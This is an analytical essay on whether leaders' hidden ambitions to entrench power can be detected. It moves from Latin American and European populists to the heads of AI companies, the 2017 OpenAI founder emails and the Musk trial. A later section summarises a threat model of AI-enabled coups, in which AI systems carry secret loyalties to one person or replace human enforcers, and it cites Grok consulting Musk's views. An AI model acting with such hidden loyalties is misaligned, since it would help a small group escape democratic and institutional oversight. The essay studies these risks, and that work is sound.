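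Voters also take cues from politicians they trust. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Democracy Paradox, Frantz argued that a party united behind its leader can make his attacks on institutions seem normal. Such unity resembles the silence among associates that Kuran's theory predicts, except that the leader has picked associates who were already unlikely to speak up.

CNAS calls the election of a leader with a personalist party an "easily observable warning sign". Observers can check who founded a party, who funds it and who chooses its candidates without guessing at anyone's intentions. But the sign shows how little would stand in a leader's way, and is almost no evidence of whether he wants to entrench himself. Emmanuel Macron founded the party he led when he won the French presidency in 2017, and the constitution still bars him from a third consecutive term. Researchers would have to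 count all the leaders like him to calculate a false-positive rate.

The sign would have worked well for Chávez, who built his party for the 1998 election, and for Orbán, who had remade Fidesz by 2010. It would have been weaker for Erdoğan in 2002, because he had founded the AKP with other prominent politicians, including Abdullah Gül, whom he did not sideline until 2014.

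## Leaders who gave similar signs and did not entrench themselves

Before winning office, Lucio Gutiérrez in Ecuador and Ollanta Humala in Peru had records similar to that of Chávez, who had led a coup, attacked the established parties and built a party around himself. Chávez's record now looks like a warning, but Gutiérrez and Humala were both out of power within five years of taking office.

### Three rebel officers who became president

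In January 2000 Gutiérrez, then an army colonel, joined Indigenous protesters in a coup that toppled Ecuador's elected president, Jamil Mahuad. He won the presidency in November 2002 on a promise to fight corruption. His left-leaning supporters soon deserted him over the austerity he imposed to satisfy the International Monetary Fund and other lenders, according to Fox News' *Ousted president was behind 2000 coup*.

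In November 2004, opposition parties were preparing to impeach Gutiérrez for embezzlement. According to a court judgment in a database run by CEJIL, a human rights group, he formed a new majority in Congress to stop them. It included the party of Abdalá Bucaram, a former president who was hiding in Panama from criminal cases before the Supreme Court. The next month, in a special session that Gutiérrez had called, 52 of the 100 members of Congress voted to replace 27 of the court's 31 judges with their own allies. Transparency International's *Ecuador faces institutional crisis* called this an unconstitutional power play.

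Gutiérrez's attempt failed. According to a ruling in the Election Judgments database, he also dismissed the new judges by decree on 15 April 2005, as protests grew. MercoPress' *Ecuador president removed* (2005) reports that Congress removed him five days later in a session of less than an hour.

His part in the coup was therefore reasonable evidence that he might break the rules, but much weaker evidence that he planned to stay in power. He moved against the court two years into his term, to escape impeachment and repay an ally, which fits Cleary and Öztürk's account of an insecure incumbent.

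Humala's revolt had a different kind of target from those of Chávez and Gutiérrez. Crabtree (2011), in *Peru's Ollanta Humala*, describes it as a short-lived military rebellion in 2000 against the government of Alberto Fujimori, who had closed Congress in 1992 and ruled as an autocrat since. Chávez and Gutiérrez had both moved against elected presidents whose congresses were still sitting. The difference was visible at the time, though a soldier who rebels against an autocrat may still want his job.

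There were other reasons to suspect Humala. When he first ran for president, in 2006, Chávez openly supported him, and Humala's brother had led an uprising against an elected president the year before. Humala denied any part in the uprising. Common Dreams' *Ollanta Humala's Win* (2011), a left-wing opinion piece, cites leaked cables showing that his rivals asked the US embassy to help portray him as a Peruvian Chávez. Some of the warnings about Humala therefore came from people who wanted to beat him, as Pérez's warning about Chávez had.

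Ollanta Humala narrowly lost Peru's 2006 presidential election and ran again in 2011, this time with Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva as his model. On 19 May, at the urging of voters who distrusted him but feared his opponent more, he swore on a Bible to serve one five-year term and not to seek any constitutional change that would let him run again. He also promised to respect the press and the other branches of government. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Peru Presidential Election Finalists, Part 2* (2011) reports that critics called his moderation a ploy. Less than a week before the runoff, de Gramont wrote in *Peru's Presidential Elections* (2011) that it was "impossible to know the true intentions of either candidate".

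Humala's oath was more specific than anything Chávez had offered. Humala renounced the constitutional change he would have needed to stay in office, whereas Chávez had campaigned to rewrite the constitution that set his term. Humala could still have sought that change, but everyone would have seen that he was breaking his oath.

| | Chávez | Gutiérrez | Humala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of his revolt | An elected president | An elected president | An autocrat |
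| Main promise about institutions | An assembly that could dissolve Congress | To clean up corruption | One term, with no change to the rule on re-election |
| Party | Built around him | Built around him | Built around him |
| Legislature | His side won over 90% of the assembly that replaced it | He depended on shifting alliances | Center-right parties had won most seats |
| Money | An oil boom, but only from about 2003 | Austerity, just before the oil boom | A growing economy, but no comparable windfall |

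All three men led parties built around themselves, so this sign would not have distinguished them. Their support in the legislature and access to money would have been more useful for telling them apart, but these concern each man's opportunities rather than his intentions. Weyland particularly emphasizes money in *Populism's Threat to Democracy*. Chávez was on course to lose the recall vote, but won it in 2004 after rising oil prices had paid for new social programs. Gutiérrez had no such help. But Chávez's assembly had suspended Congress in 1999, when oil was still fairly cheap, so the boom better explains how he kept power than how he gained it.

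Carrión's *Populism and Regime Change* compares five Andean countries and argues that democracy's survival under a populist depends on the outcome of a decisive confrontation, or "Hobbesian moment". Chávez won his confrontation, Gutiérrez lost his, and Humala never started one. Humala kept his predecessor's central bank chief, chose a finance minister whom investors liked, according to the New Statesman, and left office in July 2016.

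Humala may nevertheless have hidden the sources of his campaign money. In April 2025 he began a 15-year sentence for money laundering in his 2006 and 2011 campaigns. Prosecutors said the money came from the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht and from Chávez's government. Cooperativa's *Ollanta Humala salió en libertad tras anulación de condena* (2026) reports that Peru's Constitutional Court annulled the conviction in July 2026, ruling that hiding campaign donations had not been a crime at the time. If the prosecutors were right about the facts, Humala hid Chávez's funding from voters but still kept his promise to leave office.

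### Radicals who promised moderation

Lula, a former metalworker and union leader, had lost three presidential elections by 2002. That June, as investors sold Brazilian bonds for fear he would default, he published a "Letter to the Brazilian People". In it he promised to honor contracts and to run a budget surplus large enough to keep the public debt from growing. He won in October and left office in January 2011 after two terms.

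In 2002, a suspicious observer could have doubted Lula's commitment to democracy. His Workers' Party had voted against Brazil's democratic constitution in 1988, although its members then signed it. He had also helped to found a network of left-wing parties that included Cuba's ruling Communists. His campaign letter did little to address these doubts because it was about debt. Erdoğan's promises that year covered courts, rights and membership of the European Union, so judging only by what the two men said, Erdoğan gave better assurances about democracy.

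Lula and Erdoğan differed most clearly in their election results. The Workers' Party won 91 of the 513 seats in Brazil's lower house, or 18%, while the AKP won 66% of the seats in Turkey's parliament. Lula's party was also 22 years old and had organized factions that argued in public, whereas the AKP was just over a year old. Lula had accepted three national defeats, which counts in his favor, but Orbán had accepted one as well. An observer in late 2002 could therefore have been somewhat confident that Erdoğan would find it easier than Lula to entrench himself, but would have had very little confidence that he was more likely to want to.

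Lula was not scrupulous, despite his weak position. In 2005 a scandal broke over his party's payments to allied members of Congress for their votes, and the Supreme Court later convicted several of his closest associates.

Rached Ghannouchi, who led the Tunisian Islamist party Ennahda, is a closer match for Erdoğan. He returned from two decades of exile after the revolution of January 2011 and promised to respect democracy and women's rights. Ennahda won 89 of the 217 seats in the election that October and governed with two secular parties.

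A year later, opponents circulated a video of Ghannouchi talking to Salafists, who wanted stricter religious rule. He urged them to be patient, and warned that secularists still controlled the media and the economy and that Islamists could not count on the army and police. He said his critics had taken his words out of context. The video shows a private statement at odds with a public one, which is the kind of evidence missing for Erdoğan. Many secular Tunisians treated it as proof of a hidden agenda.

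Yet in January 2014 Ennahda handed over the government to a non-party cabinet, after the murders of two left-wing politicians and months of protest. It lost that year's parliamentary election and accepted the result. Fear may have played a part in the handover, since Egypt's army had overthrown Morsi six months earlier. The party had also wanted a parliamentary system, while Erdoğan was asking for a presidential one within weeks of becoming prime minister. This early difference is only modest evidence, because a parliamentary system suits whoever leads the largest party. Within Ennahda, Ghannouchi was less willing to step aside. In 2020, a hundred members signed a letter urging him to respect the party's two-term limit on its leader.

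Kais Saied, a law professor with no party, was the one who entrenched himself in Tunisia. He won the presidency in 2019, suspended parliament in July 2021, and later ruled by decree and had a new constitution written. Many Tunisians who had for years suspected Ghannouchi of having a hidden plan voted for Saied, who had said during his campaign that he wanted to abolish direct elections to parliament. Police arrested Ghannouchi in 2023.

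### Berlusconi and SYRIZA

Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, scored 0.72 on the Anti-Pluralism Index before Italy's 2001 election, far above the 0.43 cut-off. SYRIZA, a radical-left Greek party, scored 0.53 before it won in January 2015. Neither party did lasting damage to democracy.

Berlusconi tried to weaken checks on his power. His majority passed two laws shielding him from prosecution while in office, and the Constitutional Court struck down both. He also backed a constitutional reform to strengthen the prime minister. Weyland describes how Berlusconi's coalition partners added their own demands until the reform was incoherent, and voters rejected it in 2006. Berlusconi lost that year's election by a tiny margin and alleged fraud, which is one of the signs on Levitsky and Ziblatt's list, but he left office. He returned in 2008 and resigned in 2011, after scandals and the defection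 of allies.

Italy had also been a democracy for over fifty years. Weyland cites later work by Svolik as showing that democracies about sixty years old face almost no risk from elected leaders. This is more reassuring than Svolik's 2014 finding.

SYRIZA's overall score may have been misleading. Medzihorsky and Lindberg also give the ratings behind it, on scales where 1 is worst. SYRIZA got 0.60 for demonizing opponents, whom it accused of serving foreign powers and banks, and 0.52 for encouraging violence, but only 0.18 for weak commitment to the democratic process. That last rating predicts autocratization almost as well as the whole index, so anyone who had looked at it alone would have worried less. In office, SYRIZA tried to cut the number of national private television licenses to four. Greece's top administrative court ruled against the law in 2016, and the government gave way. The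 party lost the 2019 election and left office.

### Loyal insiders who opened their systems

Concealment can also serve the opposite purpose. Adolfo Suárez made his career in Spain under Franco's dictatorship. He ran state television and then became the minister in charge of the National Movement, the only legal political organization. When King Juan Carlos made him prime minister in July 1976, many who wanted democracy despaired. The historian Ricardo de la Cierva published an article titled "What a mistake, what an immense mistake!"

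In September 1976, two months after becoming prime minister, Suárez met senior generals and left them believing he would not legalize the Communist Party. In November he persuaded Franco's parliament to vote, 425 to 59, for a law that would replace it with an elected one. He legalized the Communist Party the following April, and in June Spain held its first free election since 1936. The generals felt he had deceived them, and he probably had. He resigned in January 1981.

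Mikhail Gorbachev also rose by pleasing his elders, above all Yuri Andropov, the former KGB chief who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984. The Politburo chose Gorbachev as general secretary in March 1985. Four years later he held national elections in which many candidates had real competitors, and in 1990 the party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power.

Gorbachev had hidden less than Suárez. He had already called for more openness and for democratization in a speech in December 1984. The most striking evidence that he was privately disillusioned comes from memoirs, which report that he told his future foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that everything had gone rotten. He seems to have wanted to repair Communist rule in 1985 and to have gone much further as he met resistance. Ambitions can evidently change in office, toward reform as well as toward seizing power.

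A secret police file on the young Suárez or Gorbachev would probably have looked much like one on the young Putin or Xi, recording years of obedience and few opinions. Patrons who promote people for loyalty risk choosing a hidden reformer as well as a hidden autocrat. Someone who discovered in 1975 that Suárez was hiding his views still would not have known whether he was a danger to Spain.

### Ambition without opportunity

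Some of these men may have wanted to become autocrats but never got the chance, in which case the early signs did reflect their aims. Weyland makes the most systematic case that opportunity decides the outcome. His table covers 30 cases of populists in government in Latin America and Europe. The leader "suffocated" democracy in six cases, all of which combined weak institutions with an unusual opportunity.

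| Weakness in the system | Opportunity | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| A presidential system with a recent history of great instability | A windfall from oil or gas | Chávez, Morales, Correa |
| A presidential system in which a president could override the rules | An economic crisis and a large insurgency together | Fujimori |
| A parliamentary system with rules that were easy to change | An economic crisis | Orbán, Erdoğan |

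None of the other 24 had a full combination, and none destroyed democracy. The table doesn't cover what leaders wanted. If the table is right, anyone trying to predict a takeover should study conditions in the country before studying the leader.

But Weyland worked out the three combinations from the same cases they explain, and with only six successes it is fairly easy to find rules that fit. Some of the coding is also debatable. Weyland counts a fall in output of more than 5% in a year as an economic crisis, yet the table lists no crisis for SYRIZA's leader, Alexis Tsipras. Greece had lost about a quarter of its output since 2008, although the worst was over by 2014. If Weyland had counted this as a crisis, Tsipras would have had the same combination as Orbán and Erdoğan but a different outcome.

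"Suffocated" also overstates how permanent the outcome was. Fujimori fled in 2000, Correa stepped down in 2017 and his chosen successor turned against him, and Orbán lost an election in 2026. *Latin America Erupts* (2021) counts Morales, who lost power in 2019, among the leaders who failed to consolidate authoritarian rule.

The larger problem is that Weyland assumes populists have this ambition. He treats populism as a drive for personal power that never stops, so a populist who leaves on time must have met an obstacle. Weyland (2024), in *“Bolivarian” and Left-Wing Populism in Latin America*, writes that presidents who had neither a windfall nor an unstable system failed to "still their power hunger". On that reading, nothing a populist did could show that he or she lacked the hunger.

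It is more useful to ask which of these leaders tried to entrench themselves. Gutiérrez did, and so did Berlusconi, at least to protect himself. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia sought a third term and gave up only when the Constitutional Court ruled against him in 2010. The reply is largely right about these three.

The argument that constraints prevented entrenchment is weaker for Humala. De Gramont predicted before the election that a hostile Congress and press would constrain him and that he lacked Chávez's following. *Continuity by Surprise* observes that he does not seem to have been converted to free-market ideas, so constraints may well explain his economic policy. But there is no sign that he tried to lift the limit on his own term. Opponents suspected that his wife would run in 2016 to keep the family in power, but she didn't.

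Lula came closest to having a chance to entrench himself and turning it down. In his second term his approval was around 80%, Brazil's exports were booming, and allies in Congress proposed an amendment to let him run for a third term, which he refused. But the amendment needed three-fifths of both houses, and the Senate had recently defeated him on an important tax, so he may have judged that it would fail.

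How much this matters depends on whether the index is used to judge a winner's aims or to predict damage to democracy. Autocratization followed 56 of the 193 anti-pluralist victories that Medzihorsky and Lindberg studied, so the index predicted damage correctly in 29% of these cases. If half of the other 137 winners also wanted to dismantle democracy but could not, the index would have been right about the winner's aims in 65% of them all.

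Public opinion seems to help restrain such governments. In about 100 democracies between 1990 and 2019, anti-pluralist governments tended to do more damage where citizens were less committed to democracy, as measured by millions of survey responses. Where that commitment is strong, a government has more reason to fear protests and lost votes. There was no consistent evidence that public support for democracy kept anti-pluralists out of government in the first place. Public support also failed to protect democracy in Bolivia and Venezuela, where it was rising as Morales and Chávez dismantled their democracies.

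## What is on record about the aims of AI company leaders

No public evidence establishes that the head of any AI company is trying to seize political power. The question comes up because advanced AI could help someone who was. Chávez, Erdoğan and Putin needed soldiers, judges and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them could have refused. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the British research group Forethought, argues that AI could do such work instead, so that a small group could stage a coup even in an established democracy.

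Forethought describes AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. The head of an institution could make a workforce of such systems loyal to himself alone. Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup using such AI.

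This argument is about opportunity and, like Weyland's table of populists, does not establish what any of these people want. The leaders are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. There is far more private evidence about Altman and Musk than about the others because they faced each other in court.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other in 2017

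Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of intellectual work, and did not want Google to build it first. Altman had described this aim to Musk in a May 2015 email, the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

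By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. In September, a go-between told Brockman that Musk sounded fairly firm about owning 50% to 60% of it. OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' messages from this period while Musk was suing it, so one side in the lawsuit chose which messages to release.

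Musk then proposed a board on which he could appoint four directors and the other three men would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to perhaps 16 members, which would leave him a quarter of the votes. OpenAI's commentary quotes only the first half of his sentence.

But Musk's proposal also required all but one of the existing directors to approve any new director. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could therefore have blocked every addition and preserved his majority.

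On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them that it was extremely important to him. As an example, they said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

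The two men worried mainly about ambition that Musk might develop later. They took his stated intentions more or less at face value, but feared that he would keep absolute control of the company "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it.

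They were just as blunt with Altman. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments because they did not understand what he was after, and that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats these doubts as an early sign of later conflicts at the company. In the same email, however, they credited Altman with acting as a counterbalance to Musk and standing his ground on who would control AGI.

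Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, and that they could either continue it as a nonprofit or do something on their own. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Neither reply answered the questions about motives.

Sutskever and Brockman also explained why they had not objected sooner. They had been afraid of harming the relationship and losing Musk and Altman as partners, and the prospect of making money within two or three years had made them less inclined to argue about control. This is preference falsification by a leader's associates, which they described at the time rather than later in memoirs. They objected together, just before the commitment that would have made objecting much harder.

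The email is good evidence of what Sutskever and Brockman, two close colleagues of Musk and Altman, feared in 2017. It is weaker evidence of what Musk and Altman wanted, because it reports no private statement by either man that he wanted to rule anything beyond a company. Sutskever and Brockman were also negotiating for their own shares of that company.

### What the trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that Musk had at first asked for 90% of OpenAI's equity, according to DW. Altman also said that Musk claimed to want control only in OpenAI's early days but would not sign a contract to that effect (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).

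If Musk did refuse, that is stronger evidence of his intentions than anything he said about them, since someone who meant to give up control would have lost little by promising it in writing. But Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier, and Quartz (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with former colleagues' accusations that he was dishonest.

In Altman's best-known story from the trial, the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died. In Fortune's version (2026), Musk said that maybe control should pass to his children. Bloomberg Government's version adds that he had not thought about it a ton, which makes the remark sound more like a careless answer than a plan for a dynasty.

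The trial ended without deciding whether anyone had betrayed the charity. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public (2026)). Musk called the outcome a technicality and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

The lawsuit also made public entries from Brockman's private journal. Musk's lawyers quoted them as proof of bad faith, and OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking. A private journal is about the best evidence of intentions there is, but readers need to see the whole entry when opposing lawyers choose the passages.

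### Promises that changed

Each of the five companies has gone back on a commitment about how it would be run or what it would do with its technology.

| Company and leader | Earlier commitment | Later change | Company's explanation | Who could dismiss the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Altman | A nonprofit would own and run the laboratory | A for-profit arm in 2019, and a public benefit corporation in 2025 | AGI costs more than donors would give | The board, which tried in 2023 |
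| Anthropic, Amodei | It would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | In February 2026 it made this depend on its lead over rivals | Rigid safety lists go out of date | The board, part of which an independent trust elects |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | Google would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms | Google dropped the pledge in February 2025 | Democracies should lead in a global competition | Google's management |
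| xAI, Musk | It would be a public benefit corporation | It gave up this status by May 2024 | None when it made the change | In practice nobody, since he controls its parent, SpaceX |
| Meta, Zuckerberg | It would release its best models openly | In July 2025 he said it would be careful about what it released | Superintelligence brings new safety risks | In practice nobody, since he holds most of the votes |

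Showing that OpenAI's leaders concealed their plans would require proof that they privately intended to abandon the nonprofit while asking for donations to it. The messages that OpenAI published suggest that their plans were less settled than that. Musk questioned the nonprofit structure in November 2015, before OpenAI was announced. In July 2017 Brockman laid out a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually to a government project. Six months later he told Musk that they should "try our best to remain a non-profit". He listed this as a way to keep the moral high ground, which he called their biggest tool, so it is hard to tell how much was principle and how much was strategy.

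Changed circumstances explain much of OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and thought that AGI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. By December 2018 Musk was telling OpenAI's leaders that they needed billions every year "or forget it". These figures explain why OpenAI needed investors, but they do not fully explain its December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

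Altman's removal was a more direct test. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. In November the board fired him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Altman did not change any rules to keep his job, so this was not entrenchment. He may well have believed what he said in June. But the board's power to remove him turned out to depend on employees who wanted him to stay and whose shares were worth more if he did.

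Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that under the February 2026 version the company promises to delay such models only while it judges itself to be well ahead of its rivals.

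That June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that under a fixed list of safety requirements, those that matter very little can take up 95% of the effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. This is a good reason to revise the list, but a weak one for making a pause depend on how close the competition is. The obvious explanation for that condition is that Anthropic did not want to stop while others went on. Its leaders could have come to see unilateral pauses as useless, or they could have found that keeping the promise would now hurt the company. No private record from 2023 has surfaced in which they admitted that they did not mean the promise.

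In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had forced it to. He called this a very substantial delay in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The timing gave Anthropic a reason to look responsible, but it also meant the delay could disappoint new shareholders.

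Critics mostly welcomed the delay but thought it too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. The group thinks this would probably take international coordination, because the American lead over China is much shorter. Amodei could still be right that the delay hurts Anthropic, because six weeks can matter a great deal to one company even if it hardly affects the field.

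Anthropic had slowed some of its work earlier in the year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that those changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism also applies to the November delay. Between February and November, Anthropic replaced a promise that could have bound it with restraint it can end at any time. Leaders would do this if they trusted their own judgment too much or if they wanted to avoid constraints for worse reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

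### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

For years, rivals have suspected Hassabis of wanting power, on very little evidence. Musk worried in 2016 that Google DeepMind would produce an AI dictatorship, according to Tom's Hardware, and Sutskever and Brockman told him in 2017 that they shared the worry. Their email mentions nothing that Hassabis had said or done. All three were building a competitor to his laboratory, partly because of this fear. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, Hassabis co-signed the public explanation. The reversal shows that Google will change its principles under competitive pressure, but it was a decision about customers and is weak evidence of whether Hassabis wants power for himself.

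xAI comes closest to concealing a change, because it did not announce that it had stopped being a public benefit corporation. Journalists reported it in August 2025, more than a year later, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. Still, the status imposes few duties that anyone can enforce, so giving it up did not gain him much power.

Musk has been unusually open about how much control he wants. In a private 2017 board proposal, he called 25% influence his minimum comfort level. In January 2024, he said publicly that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes, which he described as enough to be influential but not so much that shareholders could not overrule him. The two statements agree, though he made them more than six years apart. If this ambition is a cause for worry, people who dismiss it are discounting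 something he has declared.

In July 2025, users found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI said it had not intended this and changed Grok's instructions. In its report, Forethought warns of AI loyal to the head of an institution, and Grok's behavior was a crude version of this. A secret loyalty would be harder to spot than Grok's searches, which anyone could see.

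Meta has told investors since it went public in 2012 that Zuckerberg's special shares give him most of the votes, and they have bought the stock on those terms. In 2024 he argued that releasing AI models openly would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but a year later he was more cautious about open release. He may have become more worried about safety, or Meta may have wanted to keep valuable models to itself. Either motive would be ordinary for a business, and neither suggests a plan to take over anything beyond Meta.

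### When leaders warn about their own power

Amodei has written more than the others about the danger that companies like his could pose. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked those who might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centers, and then AI companies. He admitted that including AI companies was awkward for the head of one. He wrote that they control data centers, have the most expertise and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash, but that they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

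He therefore argued that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough. In the June essay he went further, worrying that neither governments nor companies could safely be entrusted with AI. He compared the danger to the East India Company, which took on some powers of a state. He cited Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one kind of check. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

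Critics suspect a commercial motive behind Anthropic's safety warnings. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the safety rules Amodei wants would shut out his competitors, and an analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's safety message as a way to strengthen its market position. The warnings may help Anthropic, but they would help it just as much if they were sincere.

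Altman has also warned against concentrated power, testifying that OpenAI's founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Musk had told his co-founders much the same about himself. Leaders of every kind have a reason to talk this way, so such statements are another case of pooling. Suppose that one AI leader in ten would abuse his power, and that 90% of the dangerous leaders and 95% of the harmless ones would publish a warning about concentrated power. Learning that a leader had published one would lower the chance that he was dangerous from 10% to 9.5%.

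Recruitment gives them a further reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz points out that applicants might name a practice because they want the job, and so give other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits. If so, a company could adopt safety practices to attract people who were only pretending to care about them.

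A specific promise can be better evidence of a leader's aims than a warning, if keeping it would hurt a dangerous leader more than a harmless one. In January, Amodei suggested that companies could publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda in their own favor. The rule on computing power directly addresses Forethought's fear that a few people will have exclusive access. If 60% of harmless leaders and only 20% of dangerous ones would let outsiders enforce such a rule, accepting it would lower the chance that a leader is dangerous from 10% to about 4%. These percentages are invented, but accepting the rule would lower the chance as long as harmless leaders are more likely to accept it than dangerous ones.

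Even leaders who sincerely fear what others would do with advanced AI have a reason to gather that power themselves, and may later find it hard to give up. Altman's fear of Google in 2015 was a reason to start OpenAI, and Musk's fear of DeepMind was a reason to want control of OpenAI. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

### Where the comparison with politicians breaks down

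Erdoğan and Chávez had to win over voters, and Putin and Xi had to satisfy the insiders who chose them. A company founder appoints himself. He still has to reassure investors, employees and regulators, but they don't vote on whether he should lead, so he has less need to pose as a moderate at the start. OpenAI in 2017 was a partial exception, because two founders could refuse to work under a third, and both raised objections.

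Chief executives also have no term limits, so much of what revealed politicians' ambitions, such as Chávez's referendum on abolishing the limit or Putin's decision to reset his terms, has no equivalent in a company. A founder who stays for thirty years breaks no rule, and many founders arrange their shares so that nobody can dismiss them. Entrenchment in a company is therefore common and usually harmless to everyone except shareholders. It would matter much more if control of the company brought power over a country, but no AI leader has yet used a company to gain such power. Researchers therefore have no past takeovers by AI executives to test warning signs against, whereas Medzihorsky and Lindberg had 92 cases of autocratization.

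The evidence on AI company leaders is better in one respect than the evidence on Putin in 1999 or Xi in 2012. Founders negotiate by email and text message, and lawsuits can force them to hand the messages over. Nothing comparable is public about Putin or Xi. But which messages become public depends on who sues whom. Private messages from Musk and Altman in 2017 are public, but there is almost nothing similar from Amodei, Hassabis or Zuckerberg about power over AI. Comparing these leaders by their embarrassing emails would therefore mostly measure their exposure to lawsuits.

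People also write less down when they expect outsiders to read their messages. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware, but added that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". He was probably protecting business secrets.

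## What a screen of AI leaders could and could not catch

Nobody has validated a test for hidden ambition on company leaders, so any estimate of its accuracy has to rely on error rates from other tests. The Anti-Pluralism Index correctly flagged 61% of the elections that led to autocratization and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest. As an illustration, suppose a screen of AI leaders did equally well. That is probably generous, because experts could see the contempt for democratic rules that the index measured.

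### What a flag would mean

Suppose also that 5% of the people who run AI companies, or might one day, secretly want unchecked power. Of every 1,000 current and potential leaders, 50 would be dangerous, and the screen would flag about 30 of them. It would also flag 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about 14% of the people it flagged would be dangerous.

| Share of leaders who have the ambition | Share of flagged leaders who have it | Share of passing leaders who have it | Harmless leaders flagged for each dangerous one |
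|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.5% | 32 |
| 5% | 14% | 2.5% | 6 |
| 20% | 43% | 11% | 1.3 |

In every row, four in ten of the dangerous leaders pass the screen. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A more accurate test would help, but the improvement would have to be large. For half of the flagged leaders to be dangerous, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3% at a base rate of 5%, and to 0.6% at a base rate of 1%.

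Even if the screen covered only the heads of five companies, and all five were harmless, there would be a 67% chance that it flagged at least one of them.

A board could wait for two tests to agree before it acted. If both had these error rates and made unrelated mistakes, a third of the leaders who failed both would be dangerous, up from 14% with one test. But the pair would catch only 37% of dangerous leaders. The tests' mistakes would probably also overlap, since someone who can charm an interviewer can often charm colleagues.

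### Once leaders know the test

The parties that the index scored had no reason to prepare for it, because it did not exist when they were campaigning. But people would have reason to study a screen that decided who could run an AI company, especially if they had something to hide.

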